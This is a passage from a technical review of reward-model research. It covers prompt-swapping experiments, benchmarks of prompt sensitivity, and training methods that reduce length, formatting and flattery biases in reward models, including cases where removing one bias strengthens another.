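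### Score levels and reward gaps

Mao and colleagues found that reward gaps stayed centred on their original values when the prompts changed. They tested one reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, on pairs of answers from two datasets that had been part of its training. For each pair, they compared the gap under the original prompt with the average gap under prompts drawn at random from the same dataset. They conclude that the answers mostly determine the reward gap.

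Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also swapped prompts, but their results seem to point the other way. They used six public reward models to score the 1,038 answers in HelpSteer2's validation set, first under each answer's own prompt and then under four other random prompts. The wrong prompts lowered scores by an average of 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations, depending on the model. If scores follow a bell curve, a drop of three standard deviations would put a typical answer in the lowest 0.1%. Answers scored higher under their own prompt than under any of the four wrong ones 88% to 99% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The match term that was 4 to 18 times the size of the answer effect comes from this same experiment.

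The two results are compatible because, as noted earlier, a reward gap can survive when both scores collapse. Here is an invented example:

| | Better answer | Worse answer | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right prompt | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Wrong prompt | −1.0 | −2.8 | 1.8 |

The wrong prompt lowers the two scores by 4.0 and 3.8 points, so the gap between them shrinks by only 0.2. Mao and colleagues measured gaps, while Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured score levels.

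Unlike gaps, levels also include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, which could lower both scores without any mismatch. Random swapping mostly solves this problem because each prompt is the right one for its own answers and sometimes the wrong one for others, so high and low constants cancel out on average. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski checked this by replacing every answer with the same stock reply, "Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help." The original prompt then beat the four random ones in 19% to 21% of cases, close to the 20% expected by chance. The penalty therefore depends on which answer is paired with which prompt.

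### Gaps do not always survive

The distinction between levels and gaps explains how both findings could be true of one reward model. But other results in the same study by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski suggest that the gaps often change too. For each model, they calculated a slope, which is how far apart the model scores two answers to the same prompt when people's helpfulness ratings differ by one standard deviation. If changing the prompt didn't change any of the gaps, this slope would stay the same.

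On the older HelpSteer data, which has four answers per prompt, the slopes were between 0.34 and 0.54 standard deviations under the right prompts. Under random prompts, they fell to between 0.13 and 0.26 for three of the models. For the other three, they became negative, between −0.15 and −0.22, which means these models tended to give higher scores to answers that people had rated lower. On HelpSteer2, the slopes also fell in all six models but stayed slightly positive.

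A negative slope has a plausible explanation. Suppose one response explains accurately and in detail how vaccines work, and another is vague. The detailed response is clearly better when the question is about vaccines. When the question asks for a sorting function, the detailed response is plainly off topic, while the vague one could almost be the start of an answer. An evaluator that penalizes responses for not matching the question might well prefer the vague one.

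The persistent gaps in QRM-Llama3-8B may come from testing it on its own training data. A model that has learned which of two particular answers should win can keep scoring that answer higher under any prompt. Of the six models, ArmoRM and DPA had the largest remaining slopes on HelpSteer, and both are documented as having been trained on HelpSteer ratings, though not necessarily these ones. This is only a hint, because the comparison covers just six models. Either way, one reward model is not enough to conclude that gaps generally don't depend on the question.

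Even a gap that persists isn't necessarily a fault, since an evaluator may reasonably fall back on valence when neither answer suits the prompt. Such a gap doesn't measure how much valence would influence the evaluator's choice if one answer fit the prompt better than the other.

### Is a mismatched question a fair test?

A reward model's training data contain few mismatched question-answer pairs, so a low score could mean that the text is unlike that data, not that the answer fails the request. This is a serious objection to the whole method, and some evidence supports it.

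Most reward models calculate the score at the end of the text, where a special marker normally shows that the answer is complete. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed this marker, the penalty for a random prompt fell from 3.25 to 0.28 standard deviations in URM, and from 3.16 to 0.51 in the Skywork model based on Qwen3. It fell by at least a third in all five of the core models that use an end marker. Removing the marker is an unnatural change, so this result doesn't show that the original penalty was an artefact. But it does show that scores can become unreliable when the input departs from the training format.

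Language-model judges can also behave differently on mismatched pairs. In the same study, three open judges rated answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers checked how much of each judge's probability fell on those five digits. For Llama-3.1-8B, less than 90% of the probability fell on the digits in 8.2% of ordinary cases and 23.9% of mismatched ones, so the judge was evidently more likely to write something other than a rating when the pair was mismatched. For a similar reason, Mao and colleagues left out the implicit rewards calculated from a language model trained with direct preference optimization, which can be very unstable when the prompt and answer don't belong together.

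A better test uses questions that someone might plausibly ask with the answer in hand. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried several. For each original prompt, a language model wrote three related prompts that asked for something else. They also tried questions that covered only part of the original and broader questions that included it. The table gives the average penalties in standard deviations:

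| Reward model | Random prompt | Related task | Broader question | Part of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 3.16 | 2.16 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 3.60 | 2.55 | 1.19 | 1.26 |
| Tulu 3 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| ArmoRM | 3.65 | 1.90 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| URM | 3.25 | 2.16 | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| DPA | 3.37 | 1.77 | 0.76 | 0.96 |

(The last two columns use a subset of fewer than 200 prompts.)

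The penalty generally shrinks as the new question gets closer to the original, as it should if the models respond to how well an answer fits the question. Three rewordings of the original prompt, which should not affect scores, moved them up or down by only 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations on average. For larger changes to the prompt, Tulu 3 is the exception, with nearly the same penalty for a related task as for a random prompt.

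Strangeness alone probably doesn't explain the penalty for a broader question. An answer about how vaccines work looks ordinary, though incomplete, after "How do vaccines work, and how do doctors test them?" The models still scored such answers 0.67 to 1.19 standard deviations lower, and answers scored higher with the original question than with the broader one in at least 90% of cases.

Mismatched vocabulary doesn't fully explain the penalties either. When the researchers picked wrong prompts that resembled the original in wording or meaning, instead of random ones, the penalties fell only slightly in five of the models and rose slightly in Tulu 3. However, the validation set has only 519 prompts, so even the most similar one may not be very similar to the original.

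Two models, Skywork (Llama 3.1) and DPA, tended to give the related prompts lower scores even when the stock reply replaced every answer. The original prompt still beat all three related prompts in 47% and 43% of cases respectively, compared with 25% by chance. Part of these models' related-task penalty therefore comes from something about the newly written prompts, not from how well the reply fits them.

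Real conversations offer a more natural version of the test. HelpSteer2's validation set has 163 prompts that include earlier turns of a conversation. When the researchers removed everything but the user's last message, the scores for the final answer moved by an average of 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations across seventeen models. A last message such as "Now make it shorter" is ordinary, but without the earlier turns no evaluator can tell whether the answer did what the user wanted. The shifts could go up or down, so they show that the models were sensitive to context, but not that they used it well.

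### One instruction for every answer

Differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores on HelpSteer2, but almost none of the variation in human ratings. Changing the prompt can also help explain this difference.

The prompt's own effect on the score, $p_i$ in the sum, could produce this variation. The stock reply can show this effect because it is the same for every prompt. For the three models trained on choices, prompts that gave the stock reply a high score also tended to give the real answers high scores, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.40. For the three trained on ratings, the correlations ranged from −0.30 to 0.18.

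Differences in scores between prompts could also come from the answers, because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. Two explanations of vaccines, for example, share a subject, a vocabulary and perhaps a careful tone. If a reward model generally gives medical explanations higher scores than limericks, its scores will differ between prompts that ask for one and prompts that ask for the other, even if the prompts have no effect.

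To separate the two, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with a fixed instruction such as "Please respond," which made the prompt effect the same for every answer. Between 44% and 59% of the variation still lay between groups of answers written for different original prompts. Two recent language-model judges gave similar results, with the share going from 46% to 45% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 50% to 54% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

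The shares hardly changed, but this doesn't show that the models had ignored the original prompts, because a share measures how much variation there is between the groups, not which groups score high. For Skywork (Llama 3.1), the share was 45% with the original prompts and 44% with the fixed instruction, but the groups' average scores under the two conditions correlated at only 0.13, so the groups were mostly in a different order. Tulu 3, which had the smallest penalty for wrong prompts, had the highest correlation, at 0.81.

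On HelpSteer, 26% of the variation in human ratings lies between prompts. With the original prompts, the models' average score for each prompt also correlated with the average human rating, at 0.40 to 0.58. Under the fixed instruction, the correlations fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. So the models have strong general preferences for some kinds of answer, but those preferences have little to do with which prompts got helpful answers.

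HelpSteer2's raters may have considered the prompts even though the human figure for that dataset is almost zero. A rater who asks how well each answer serves its own question may give a good recipe and a good proof the same mark. The raters also scored the answers to a prompt one after another, which may have led them to use the scale to compare those answers, whereas HelpSteer's raters scored each answer independently. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski can't separate this difference from others between the datasets, such as which models wrote the answers. Human ratings can vary between prompts when the criterion calls for it. For complexity, 63% of the variation in HelpSteer2's validation set lies between prompts, presumably because some questions need more expert answers than others.

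### Removing the question in mathematics

A simpler change is to delete the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, using reward models that estimate whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. They also shuffled the questions so that each solution appeared with a different problem. In another test, they kept the correct question but replaced its numbers with random ones.

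Deleting the question changed the scores least. Shuffling changed them more, and changing the numbers generally changed them most, especially on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. Xu and colleagues conclude that the question matters little and that reward models mainly measure a solution's consistency.

They then tested how well the scores pick out correct solutions. A language model wrote eight solutions to each problem, the reward model chose the one with the highest score, and the researchers counted how often that solution was right. These are the average percentages over four sets of problems:

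| Reward model | Right question | No question | Wrong question | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, judging the outcome | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 24.8 |
| Llama, judging each step | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 | 24.8 |
| Skywork 1.5B | 66.2 | 66.0 | 65.2 | 64.4 |
| Skywork 7B | 66.7 | 65.8 | 64.4 | 64.4 |

(The Llama rows and the Skywork rows use different models to write the solutions, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.)

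The first Llama reward model improved on no selection by 10.4 percentage points when given the right question, and by 7.4 points, or about 70% as much, when given no question. When given a wrong question, it did no better than no selection.

A worked solution contains much of its question, so the small loss from deleting the question is weaker evidence than it seems that reward models ignore the question. For example, the problem is easy to infer from "Anna has 12 apples and gives away 5, so she has 12 − 5 = 7." A reward model can check the arithmetic and may also guess the question, much as the small models described earlier could guess a prompt from an answer. If it does, its judgment still depends on how well the solution fits the question it inferred.

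The result with wrong questions is what we would expect from an evaluator that scores how well a solution fits the question. All eight solutions are wrong for the shuffled problem, so an ideal evaluator would score them all near zero, and its choice among them would be arbitrary. It would pick a correct solution to the original problem about as often as with no selection, as happened with the two Llama models and the larger Skywork model. An evaluator that ignored the question would have kept choosing well. Because the choice depends only on how the evaluator ranks eight solutions to the same problem, the result is also evidence that reward gaps between solutions can change when the question does.

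The smaller Skywork model is closer to the answer-only pattern, because it kept nearly half of its benefit under wrong questions. But the whole benefit was only 1.8 percentage points, so that fraction is uncertain.

In another test, Xu and colleagues kept the question but deleted everything in the solution except the final answer. This changed the scores more than deleting the question did. An evaluator that solved the problem itself could have checked the final answer without the steps. These reward models apparently rely on the steps, so they may detect that a solution doesn't belong to a question without being able to determine whether its answer is right.

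### Predicting preferences without the question

The same approach works on a dataset. If a model can predict people's choices without seeing the question, either people judged the answers largely without regard to the question or the answers reveal enough about it.

Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, set out a method for measuring how much any part of the input helps to predict a label. It requires training one model to predict the label from that part and another to predict it from nothing at all, which can only learn how common each label is. For one example, the information gained is

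$$\log_2 q(\text{label} \mid \text{input}) - \log_2 q_0(\text{label})$$

where $q$ is the probability from the model that sees the input and $q_0$ the probability from the model that doesn't. If the probability of the correct label rises from 50% to 80%, the gain is 0.68 bits. Averaging over new examples gives the information that this type of model can use, so a stronger type might find more. For a choice between two equally common labels, the maximum is 1 bit.

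In a well-known dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the full sentences gave 0.969 bits of information about the labels. The words that the two sentences share gave 0.289 bits on their own, nearly 30% as much, although shared words shouldn't settle the question. In a dataset of abusive tweets, a list of offensive words gave 0.563 of the 0.649 bits that the full tweets gave.

Zhang and colleagues found that the difference in length between two answers is a common clue of this kind in preference data. A model can measure length without reading the question, so this is evidence of a prompt-free component in the labels. That component may be small, because the study's tests generally count a feature as informative if it gives more than 0.01 bits of information. A feature that predicts a balanced choice correctly 56% of the time would pass that threshold.

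We could measure how much the prompt adds by comparing a model that sees only the two answers with one that also sees the prompt. Suppose the answers alone give 0.25 bits about which one people prefer, and adding the prompt raises this to 0.30. The extra 0.05 bits would be information that the answers don't supply. But this figure would underestimate how much people care whether an answer fits the prompt, because the answers themselves hint at what the prompt was. If both answers explain vaccines, the prompt was probably about vaccines, so the model that sees only the answers can learn to reward the one that explains them better.

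Reward scores are also partly predictable from the answer. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained several simple models on numerical summaries of the answers' meaning and features of their text. These models explained 7% to 35% of the variation in the six reward models' scores on new prompts. The simple models are weak predictors, so the answers probably contain more information about the scores than these percentages suggest. The unexplained variation includes whatever the simple models missed, so it isn't a measure of appropriateness.

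### When the question decides which style should win

Random prompts and missing questions test whether an evaluator detects that an answer is off topic. In practice, most answers are on topic but differ in how well they suit what the user asked for. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark for this finer kind of fit, with 1,097 sets of four answers on chat, writing, reasoning and safety topics.

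For each set, language models wrote four answers to one request, varying in formality, length, technical level, objectivity and structure. Another model then read all four and wrote a new prompt for each answer, for which that answer would be the most suitable of the four. In one set about the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse, highly formal answer was paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one with a request for an explanation to use in a community safety workshop for teenagers.

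This design is close to the full crossed table that ordinary datasets lack. Every answer appears under all four prompts and should win under exactly one. An evaluator that ignored the prompt would always pick the same one of the four answers and be right 25% of the time. If it compared answers in pairs, it would be right exactly half the time, since each answer in a pair should win once. The arbitrary constants don't matter because the benchmark compares answers only under the same prompt.

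Here is how some of the evaluators did:

| Evaluator | Correct in pairs | Correct out of four |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the prompt (calculated) | 50% | 25% |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| URM | 67.3% | 45.3% |
| Tulu 3 reward model | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Tulu 3, implicit reward | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rating answers one at a time | 43.8% | 20.0% |

The best result out of four for any of the 24 evaluators was 49.3%. The score in the last row is lower than an evaluator that ignores the prompt would get, probably because the benchmark counts ties as errors. A judge that rates answers one at a time often gives two of them the same mark.

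We can use the accuracy in pairs to work out how often a preference follows the prompt. The evaluator compares the same two answers under each of the two prompts written for them. It scores two out of two if it prefers the right answer under each prompt, one if it prefers the same answer both times, and zero if it reverses its preference in the wrong direction. An accuracy of 70% means that correct reversals outnumber wrong ones by 40 percentage points. If there were no wrong reversals, Skywork V2 (Qwen3) would have reversed its preference correctly for 40% of the pairs and preferred the same answer both times for the other 60%.

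The same reward model had scored 99% of HelpSteer2 answers higher under their own prompts than under four random ones. It evidently detects whether an answer fits the question, but when several answers fit, its general preferences among them often outweigh what the user asked for. Tulu 3 was the least sensitive of the core models to random prompts, and it had the lowest accuracy of the reward models in this table, apart from its implicit-reward counterpart.

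RMGAP avoids most of the objection about unnatural inputs, because a person might easily get a legal definition when they wanted a simple explanation. Its labels are its weak point, because language models wrote the prompts, two more reviewed them, GPT-5.1 settled disagreements, and people inspected a random 20% of the sets. Some apparent errors may be cases where a reasonable person would also disagree with the label, so the best achievable score may be below 100%. The prompts also tend to state the style they call for, so an evaluator could do well by matching "precise legal definition" to formal prose and still miss needs that a user hasn't stated.

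## Training evaluators to rely less on the answer alone

Even the best reward models on RMGAP often preferred the same answer regardless of the prompt. If valence and appropriateness are separable in an evaluator, developers should be able to train it to shrink the prompt-free part of its reward gaps without shrinking the prompt-related part.

### Adding comparisons that depend on the question

Ordinary preference data does little to train a reward model to use the prompt, because both answers in each pair usually fit it. RRM, Liu and colleagues' method of moving answers between prompts, adds comparisons in which only one answer fits. They started with 700,000 pairs and gave each prompt four extra answers from two other randomly chosen prompts. This added eight comparisons per prompt in which one of its own answers beats an extra answer, and six ties between extra answers.

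Most of these comparisons are too easy to teach a model much. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. The target for a tie is 0.5, so they kept a tie if the model's prediction was 80–20 and dropped it if the prediction was 60–40. The comparisons they kept and the original pairs came to 2.4 million examples.

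In the original data, the preferred answer is longer in about 60% of pairs, so a model can do fairly well by favouring length. Favouring length is much less useful in the new comparisons, where the same long answer is preferred under its own prompt and rejected under another.

A reward model trained on the larger dataset scored 84.15% on RewardBench, up from 80.61%. Its accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on Chat Hard, the part with the most misleading answers, and from 78.5% to 83.9% on safety, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. When each model picked the best of 64 answers to every question, the new model's picks were also shorter, averaging 1,770 characters compared with 2,992 for the ordinary model's.

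The ties are the only new comparisons that train the model to ignore a difference between two answers, but they contributed little. When Liu and colleagues trained a reward model without them and used its labels to train a policy, the policy did slightly worse on one benchmark (a length-adjusted win rate of 51.7% against GPT-4, compared with 52.5% with the ties) and slightly better on another (8.44 out of 10, compared with 8.31). Most of the benefit evidently came from training the model to recognize answers to the wrong question.

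Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, make more precise comparisons. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, first lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or clarity. It then rewrites an answer to be better or worse on one of them, changing as little else as possible, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. The researchers also put pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, under an unrelated question and label them as ties. The training loss for a tie is

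$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(g)+\log\sigma(-g)\big]$$

where $g$ is the reward gap and $\sigma$ is the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the gap is 0, and rises to 1.13 for a gap of 2 in either direction.

Training can pair an accurate paragraph about vaccines with a copy that contains one error. The reward model learns to score the accurate paragraph higher under the vaccine question, but to score both the same under the sorting request. Accuracy then raises the score only when the answer is relevant, so some of the score for accuracy moves from the answer effect to the match effect.

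For a 9-billion-parameter model that compares two answers directly, Srivastava and colleagues report RewardBench scores of 81.2% with ordinary training, 82.5% with RRM and 87.8% with their own method. Ties did help here, since every version with some kind of tie beat the version without any. Part of the improvement over RRM may come from knowledge the reward model gained from Gemini's rewrites. When a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote them, the score was 85.2%, still above RRM's, but Gemma-3-27B is also three times the size of the reward model.

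### Changing which pairs count

Mao and colleagues change which pairs the model learns from, without adding data. At each training step, they take a batch of pairs and calculate each pair's prompt-free gap, which is the preferred answer's prompt-free score minus the rejected one's. They update the model only on pairs whose gap falls below a threshold that adjusts during training. The other pairs go back into the dataset and can be drawn again a limited number of times.

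Negative gaps count as "small" here. If the prompt-free gap is −1, the reward model generally prefers the wrong answer, so training helps whether it corrects that preference or makes the model more sensitive to the prompt. If the prompt-free gap is +3, the model may already choose correctly for reasons unrelated to the prompt, and more training on the pair could reinforce those reasons.

Mao and colleagues first tested this on data with a deliberate length bias, where the preferred answer was the longer one in 80% of pairs. With ordinary training, a 1-billion-parameter reward model averaged 50.6% on RewardBench, about the same as guessing. Training first on pairs with small prompt-free gaps gave 55.8%. Under ordinary training, the prompt-free gaps grew quickly for pairs in which the longer answer had won and shrank for the others. With the new method, they stayed near zero for both kinds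 of pair, as intended, while the prompt-related gaps grew.

In a second test, the right answer depended on an added instruction. Mao and colleagues copied half of the original pairs, reversed the preference in each copy, and added a length instruction to its prompt. The instruction asked for a response as short as possible if the longer answer had originally won, and as long as possible otherwise. A reward model can learn both versions if it uses the instruction, but the labels contradict each other if it judges only the answers. Ordinary training on the mixture scored 46.4%, compared with 52.0% for training on the original pairs alone. The new method scored 51.6%.

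RewardBench doesn't test whether a model prefers short answers when the user asks for them, so the 51.6% shows only that the reversed pairs did little damage. The method favours the original pairs because they are harder to learn, so it may have partly avoided the reversed ones. The measured prompt-related gaps are better evidence, since they were mostly positive for both the original and the reversed pairs by the end.

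An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 300,000 ordinary preference pairs averaged 0.72 on RewardBench with the plain method, 0.77 with RRM and 0.82 with Mao and colleagues' method. Some of that improvement could come from concentrating on difficult pairs, which may help regardless of why they are difficult.

#### Guessing the prompt from the answer

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, also change how much each pair counts, but they use a separate measure of fit. Like the earlier test in which small models guessed the prompt, it scores an answer by how well it reveals what the user wanted:

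1. They collect 20,000 prompts with four answers each, from different sources. The answers to one prompt should share its subject but differ in length and tone.
2. They convert each answer into a list of active features inside a language model, and each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. They train a simple decoder to predict the prompt's numbers from the answer's features.
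4. For any new answer, the decoder's squared error is the measure of fit. A low error means that the answer points clearly to its prompt.

To test the decoder, Lu and colleagues had a language model rewrite 300 preferred answers to be longer or more flattering. The original had a lower error than the rewrite in 87.7% of cases. But the preferred answer had a lower error than the rejected one only 48.7% of the time, which is about chance.

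Lu and colleagues welcome the second result as a sign that the decoder adds information missing from the human labels. The result also shows that the decoder measures only a small part of appropriateness. Two answers may both point clearly to the same question about vaccines, even if only one explains vaccines correctly. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can favour an answer that is on topic but wrong.

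They build the error into the reward model's training by changing the Bradley–Terry loss for each pair to

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_c - r_r + k(s_c - s_r)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s$ is the decoder's error, and the subscripts $c$ and $r$ mark the chosen and rejected answers. If the chosen answer's lower error makes $k(s_c - s_r)$ equal to −1, the reward gap must be 2 instead of 1 to give the chosen answer a 73% probability. Training therefore pushes the two rewards further apart.

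In practice, the adjustment is much more drastic. For the larger model, Lu and colleagues set $k$ to 64,000, so a difference in error of only 0.001 shifts the log odds by 64. If the chosen answer has the higher error by that amount, the loss is almost zero and the pair has almost no effect on the model. If it has the lower error, the pair gets full weight in training however well the model already separates the two answers. The method therefore works much like a filter that keeps the pairs where the decoder agrees with the human label. The decoder agrees about half the time, so a useful comparison would be a filter that keeps a random half of the pairs.

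With this loss, the larger model's score on RewardBench rose from 83.22% to 86.83%, but its safety score fell from 89.7% to 88.2%. A good refusal may contain little of what a dangerous request asked for, so its error can be high. Lu and colleagues switch the adjustment off when the chosen answer's error exceeds the rejected answer's by more than 0.005, which affects about 7% of pairs, but this only partly solves the problem. An answer that matches the intent of a dangerous request is related to the prompt but inappropriate.

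### Removing a named bias from the representation

None of these methods needs a list of biases to remove, whereas Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, target one named bias at a time. For length, they take the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the two answers and train a small classifier to predict from it whether the preferred answer is the longer one. They train the reward model both to predict preferences and to make the classifier's predictions uninformative. The reward model computes its scores from the same representations, so if these contained no information about which answer is longer, its predicted preference couldn't contain any either.

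The penalty for a pair is the log probability that the classifier gives the pair's true label, minus the average log probability that it gives the labels of all the pairs in the batch. Suppose the classifier is 90% sure that the preferred answer is longer, and it is right. If half of the pairs in the batch have that label, the penalty is

$$\log 0.9 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\log 0.9 + \log 0.1) \approx 1.10$$

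A 50–50 guess would give a penalty of zero. The average penalty over pairs estimates an upper limit on the mutual information between the representation and the label, so reducing the penalty should also reduce the mutual information.

The penalty modestly reduced the reward model's reliance on length. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.533 with ordinary training to 0.468, so length still accounted for 22% of the variation in scores, down from 28%. The penalty reduced reliance on formatting much more. Li and colleagues planted a small number of training pairs in which a bold or bulleted version of an answer beat the plain version. An ordinary reward model then preferred bold answers 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time, compared with 51.2% and 52.0% for a model trained with the penalty. Accuracy fell from 98.3% to 93.0% on one part of RewardBench but rose by about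 7 to 9 points on the other three.

The effect of formatting on a reward model may be easier to remove than the effect of length, because bold type adds no content to an otherwise identical answer. Extra length usually does add content, some of which people want. A reward model that ignored everything correlated with length would also ignore much of what makes an explanation complete.

Li and colleagues then tried to remove length bias and flattery bias together. They planted the phrase "Yes, you are right" in some answers, more often in preferred ones. Targeting both biases weakened each of them, but less than targeting it alone did. The correlation between length and reward fell from 0.481 to 0.424 when they targeted length alone, and to 0.445 when they targeted both. When they added the phrase to rejected answers as a test, the model was right 82.6% of the time after ordinary training,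 88.6% after targeting flattery alone, and 84.4% after targeting both.

### What a higher benchmark score shows

All of these methods raise scores on RewardBench, but a higher score has several possible explanations. Suppose the better answer leads by 1 point on fit to the question but trails by 2 points on polish. An evaluator that gives each a weight of 1 rates the better answer 1 point lower overall and picks the wrong one. Training could cut the weight on polish to 0.4, which would put the better answer ahead by 0.2, or raise the weight on fit to 2.5, which would put it ahead by 0.5. It could also teach the evaluator to detect a factual error in the polished answer without changing either weight. The benchmark score would improve equally in all three cases, but in the last one the evaluator may not have become any more sensitive to the question.

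The pattern across the parts of RewardBench could be more informative, if it were stable. Three other groups trained their own versions of RRM to compare with their methods. Here is how much RRM changed accuracy in each case, in percentage points:

| Group | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | +14.0 | +5.4 | −4.0 |
| Mao and colleagues (8B) | +6 | +8 | +4 |
| Lu and colleagues (9B) | +4.6 | −8.8 | +8.5 |
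| Srivastava and colleagues (9B, direct comparison) | +7.4 | −2.8 | +1.4 |

The groups used different data, and Lu and colleagues had to adapt the ties to a model that scores answers one at a time. Safety and reasoning scores rose in some versions and fell in others, and only Chat Hard improved every time. Many of its pairs contrast a good answer with a fluent reply to a slightly different instruction, which is close to what RRM's extra comparisons train for. The consistent gain is therefore reasonable evidence that training can make a reward model more sensitive to the question, but it doesn't show that the model's general preferences became weaker.

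To show that, we need to measure both qualities before and after training. Lu and colleagues come closest. For each preferred answer, they made a shorter version, a longer version, and a long version that drifted off topic. Accuracy in choosing between the longer and shorter versions rose from 24.6% under ordinary training to 48.0%, where 50% would mean that length made no difference. The model preferred the long answer that stayed on topic to the one that drifted in 64.2% of cases, up from 50.0%. So one model became less sensitive to length and more sensitive to topic. These figures cover only the roughly one hundred helpfulness questions, and a language model wrote all the versions.

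Even a larger test of this kind would show only that length can be separated from topic. Valence also includes qualities worth keeping, such as truthfulness and clarity. To test the broader claim that appropriateness is separate from valence, researchers could change the weight on general quality and use swapped prompts to check whether sensitivity to fit stays the same, then do the reverse.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

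A policy in training produces new answers and can change in ways that a fixed benchmark doesn't cover. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model against a public reward model, subtracting a penalty for length from the reward. With the strongest penalty, the average answer fell from 204 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 170, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy fell from 56% to 41% on trivia questions, though it didn't change on multiple-choice questions. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy where they had started, so the penalty caused both changes.

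Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models already favour confident answers. When longer answers earn less reward, sounding confident becomes a relatively more effective way to raise the reward. The loss of accuracy may have a simpler cause, since shorter responses leave the model less room to work out an answer.

A small calculation shows how one bias can grow when we remove another. Suppose that the features of the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution, and that the reward is a weighted sum of these features. Training with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model then changes the average of feature $j$ by

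$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k C_{jk}\,w_k$$

where $C_{jk}$ is the covariance of features $j$ and $k$ in the starting model's answers, $w_k$ is the reward for one unit of feature $k$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the drift penalty. Let length and confidence each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of −0.5, because longer answers hedge more. With both rewards and $\beta$ set to 1, training raises each average by 0.5. If we remove the reward for length, length falls by 0.5 and confidence rises by 1. The reward for confidence hasn't changed, but its effect has doubled.

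If length and confidence were unrelated in the starting model's answers, confidence would rise by 1 with or without the reward for length, so removing that reward would do no harm. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that the outcome depends on the starting model as well as the reward model. With the same reward model and benchmark data, the same correction can succeed with one starting model but replace one bias with another, or just lower quality, with a different one. No score calculated from the benchmark data can distinguish these outcomes, even if we know the true quality of every answer in it.

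They also found this kind of problem in a published correction for length, which estimates how reward rises with length and subtracts the trend. On one set of questions, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled all the answers. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, three of them more strongly than they had favoured longer ones before. The choice between two answers depends on the correlation within a prompt, so the drop in the pooled correlation does not show that the correction worked.

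Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning and found none with enough evidence to confirm success. Twelve reported better policies after training but didn't track enough other traits to rule out a new bias. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and flattery in the trained policy's own answers.

Substitution isn't inevitable, and it need not affect every related trait. Flattery didn't change significantly in the training experiment, although a length penalty might encourage it because flattering replies can be shorter. In 14,375 replies from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, the replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter. Li and colleagues also tried a fixed length penalty with an 8-billion-parameter model. Compared with the starting model,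 accuracy on trivia rose from 32.6% to 47.2%, while accuracy on school mathematics fell from 83.9% to 76.0%.

### A shared component worth keeping

The methods so far target the answer effect, which stays with an answer from prompt to prompt. All the answers to one prompt also share a prompt effect, which Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried removing from the scores of their six core reward models. For each prompt, they had two small language models write twelve reference answers, then subtracted the average score of those answers from the score of every answer under evaluation.

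This procedure, called centring, doesn't change the reward gaps between answers to the same prompt, so it preserves their ranking, including any bias towards long or polished answers. But it can change which answers a developer selects from across many prompts. Suppose two answers to one prompt score 8 and 6, two answers to another score 5 and 3, and the reference averages are 7 and 4. A developer who keeps the best two by raw score takes both answers to the first prompt. Subtracting the averages gives scores of 1, −1, 1 and −1, so the developer takes one answer from each prompt. If both answers to the first prompt are better than those to the second, centring has made the selection worse.

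This happened on HelpSteer. The researchers kept the top 30% of 1,512 answers, or 454. Answers selected by raw score had an average human helpfulness rating of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the reward model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Centring lowered the average by 0.07 to 0.33 points. For the model with the largest loss, it replaced half of the selected answers. The removed answers had an average rating of 3.31, and the added ones 2.65. Most of the loss came from selecting fewer answers from the prompts that had the best answers. Centring also lowered the quality of the answers selected using two language-model judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, by 0.10 and 0.22 points.

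The average score of a prompt's reference answers reflects the quality and fit of those answers as well as the prompt. The experiment therefore shows that this average contains useful information, but not that all of the information comes from the prompt. The result may depend on the dataset, since helpfulness on HelpSteer really differs between prompts. Centring also lowered quality for all six models in a test of instruction-following and for five of the six in a test of news summaries.

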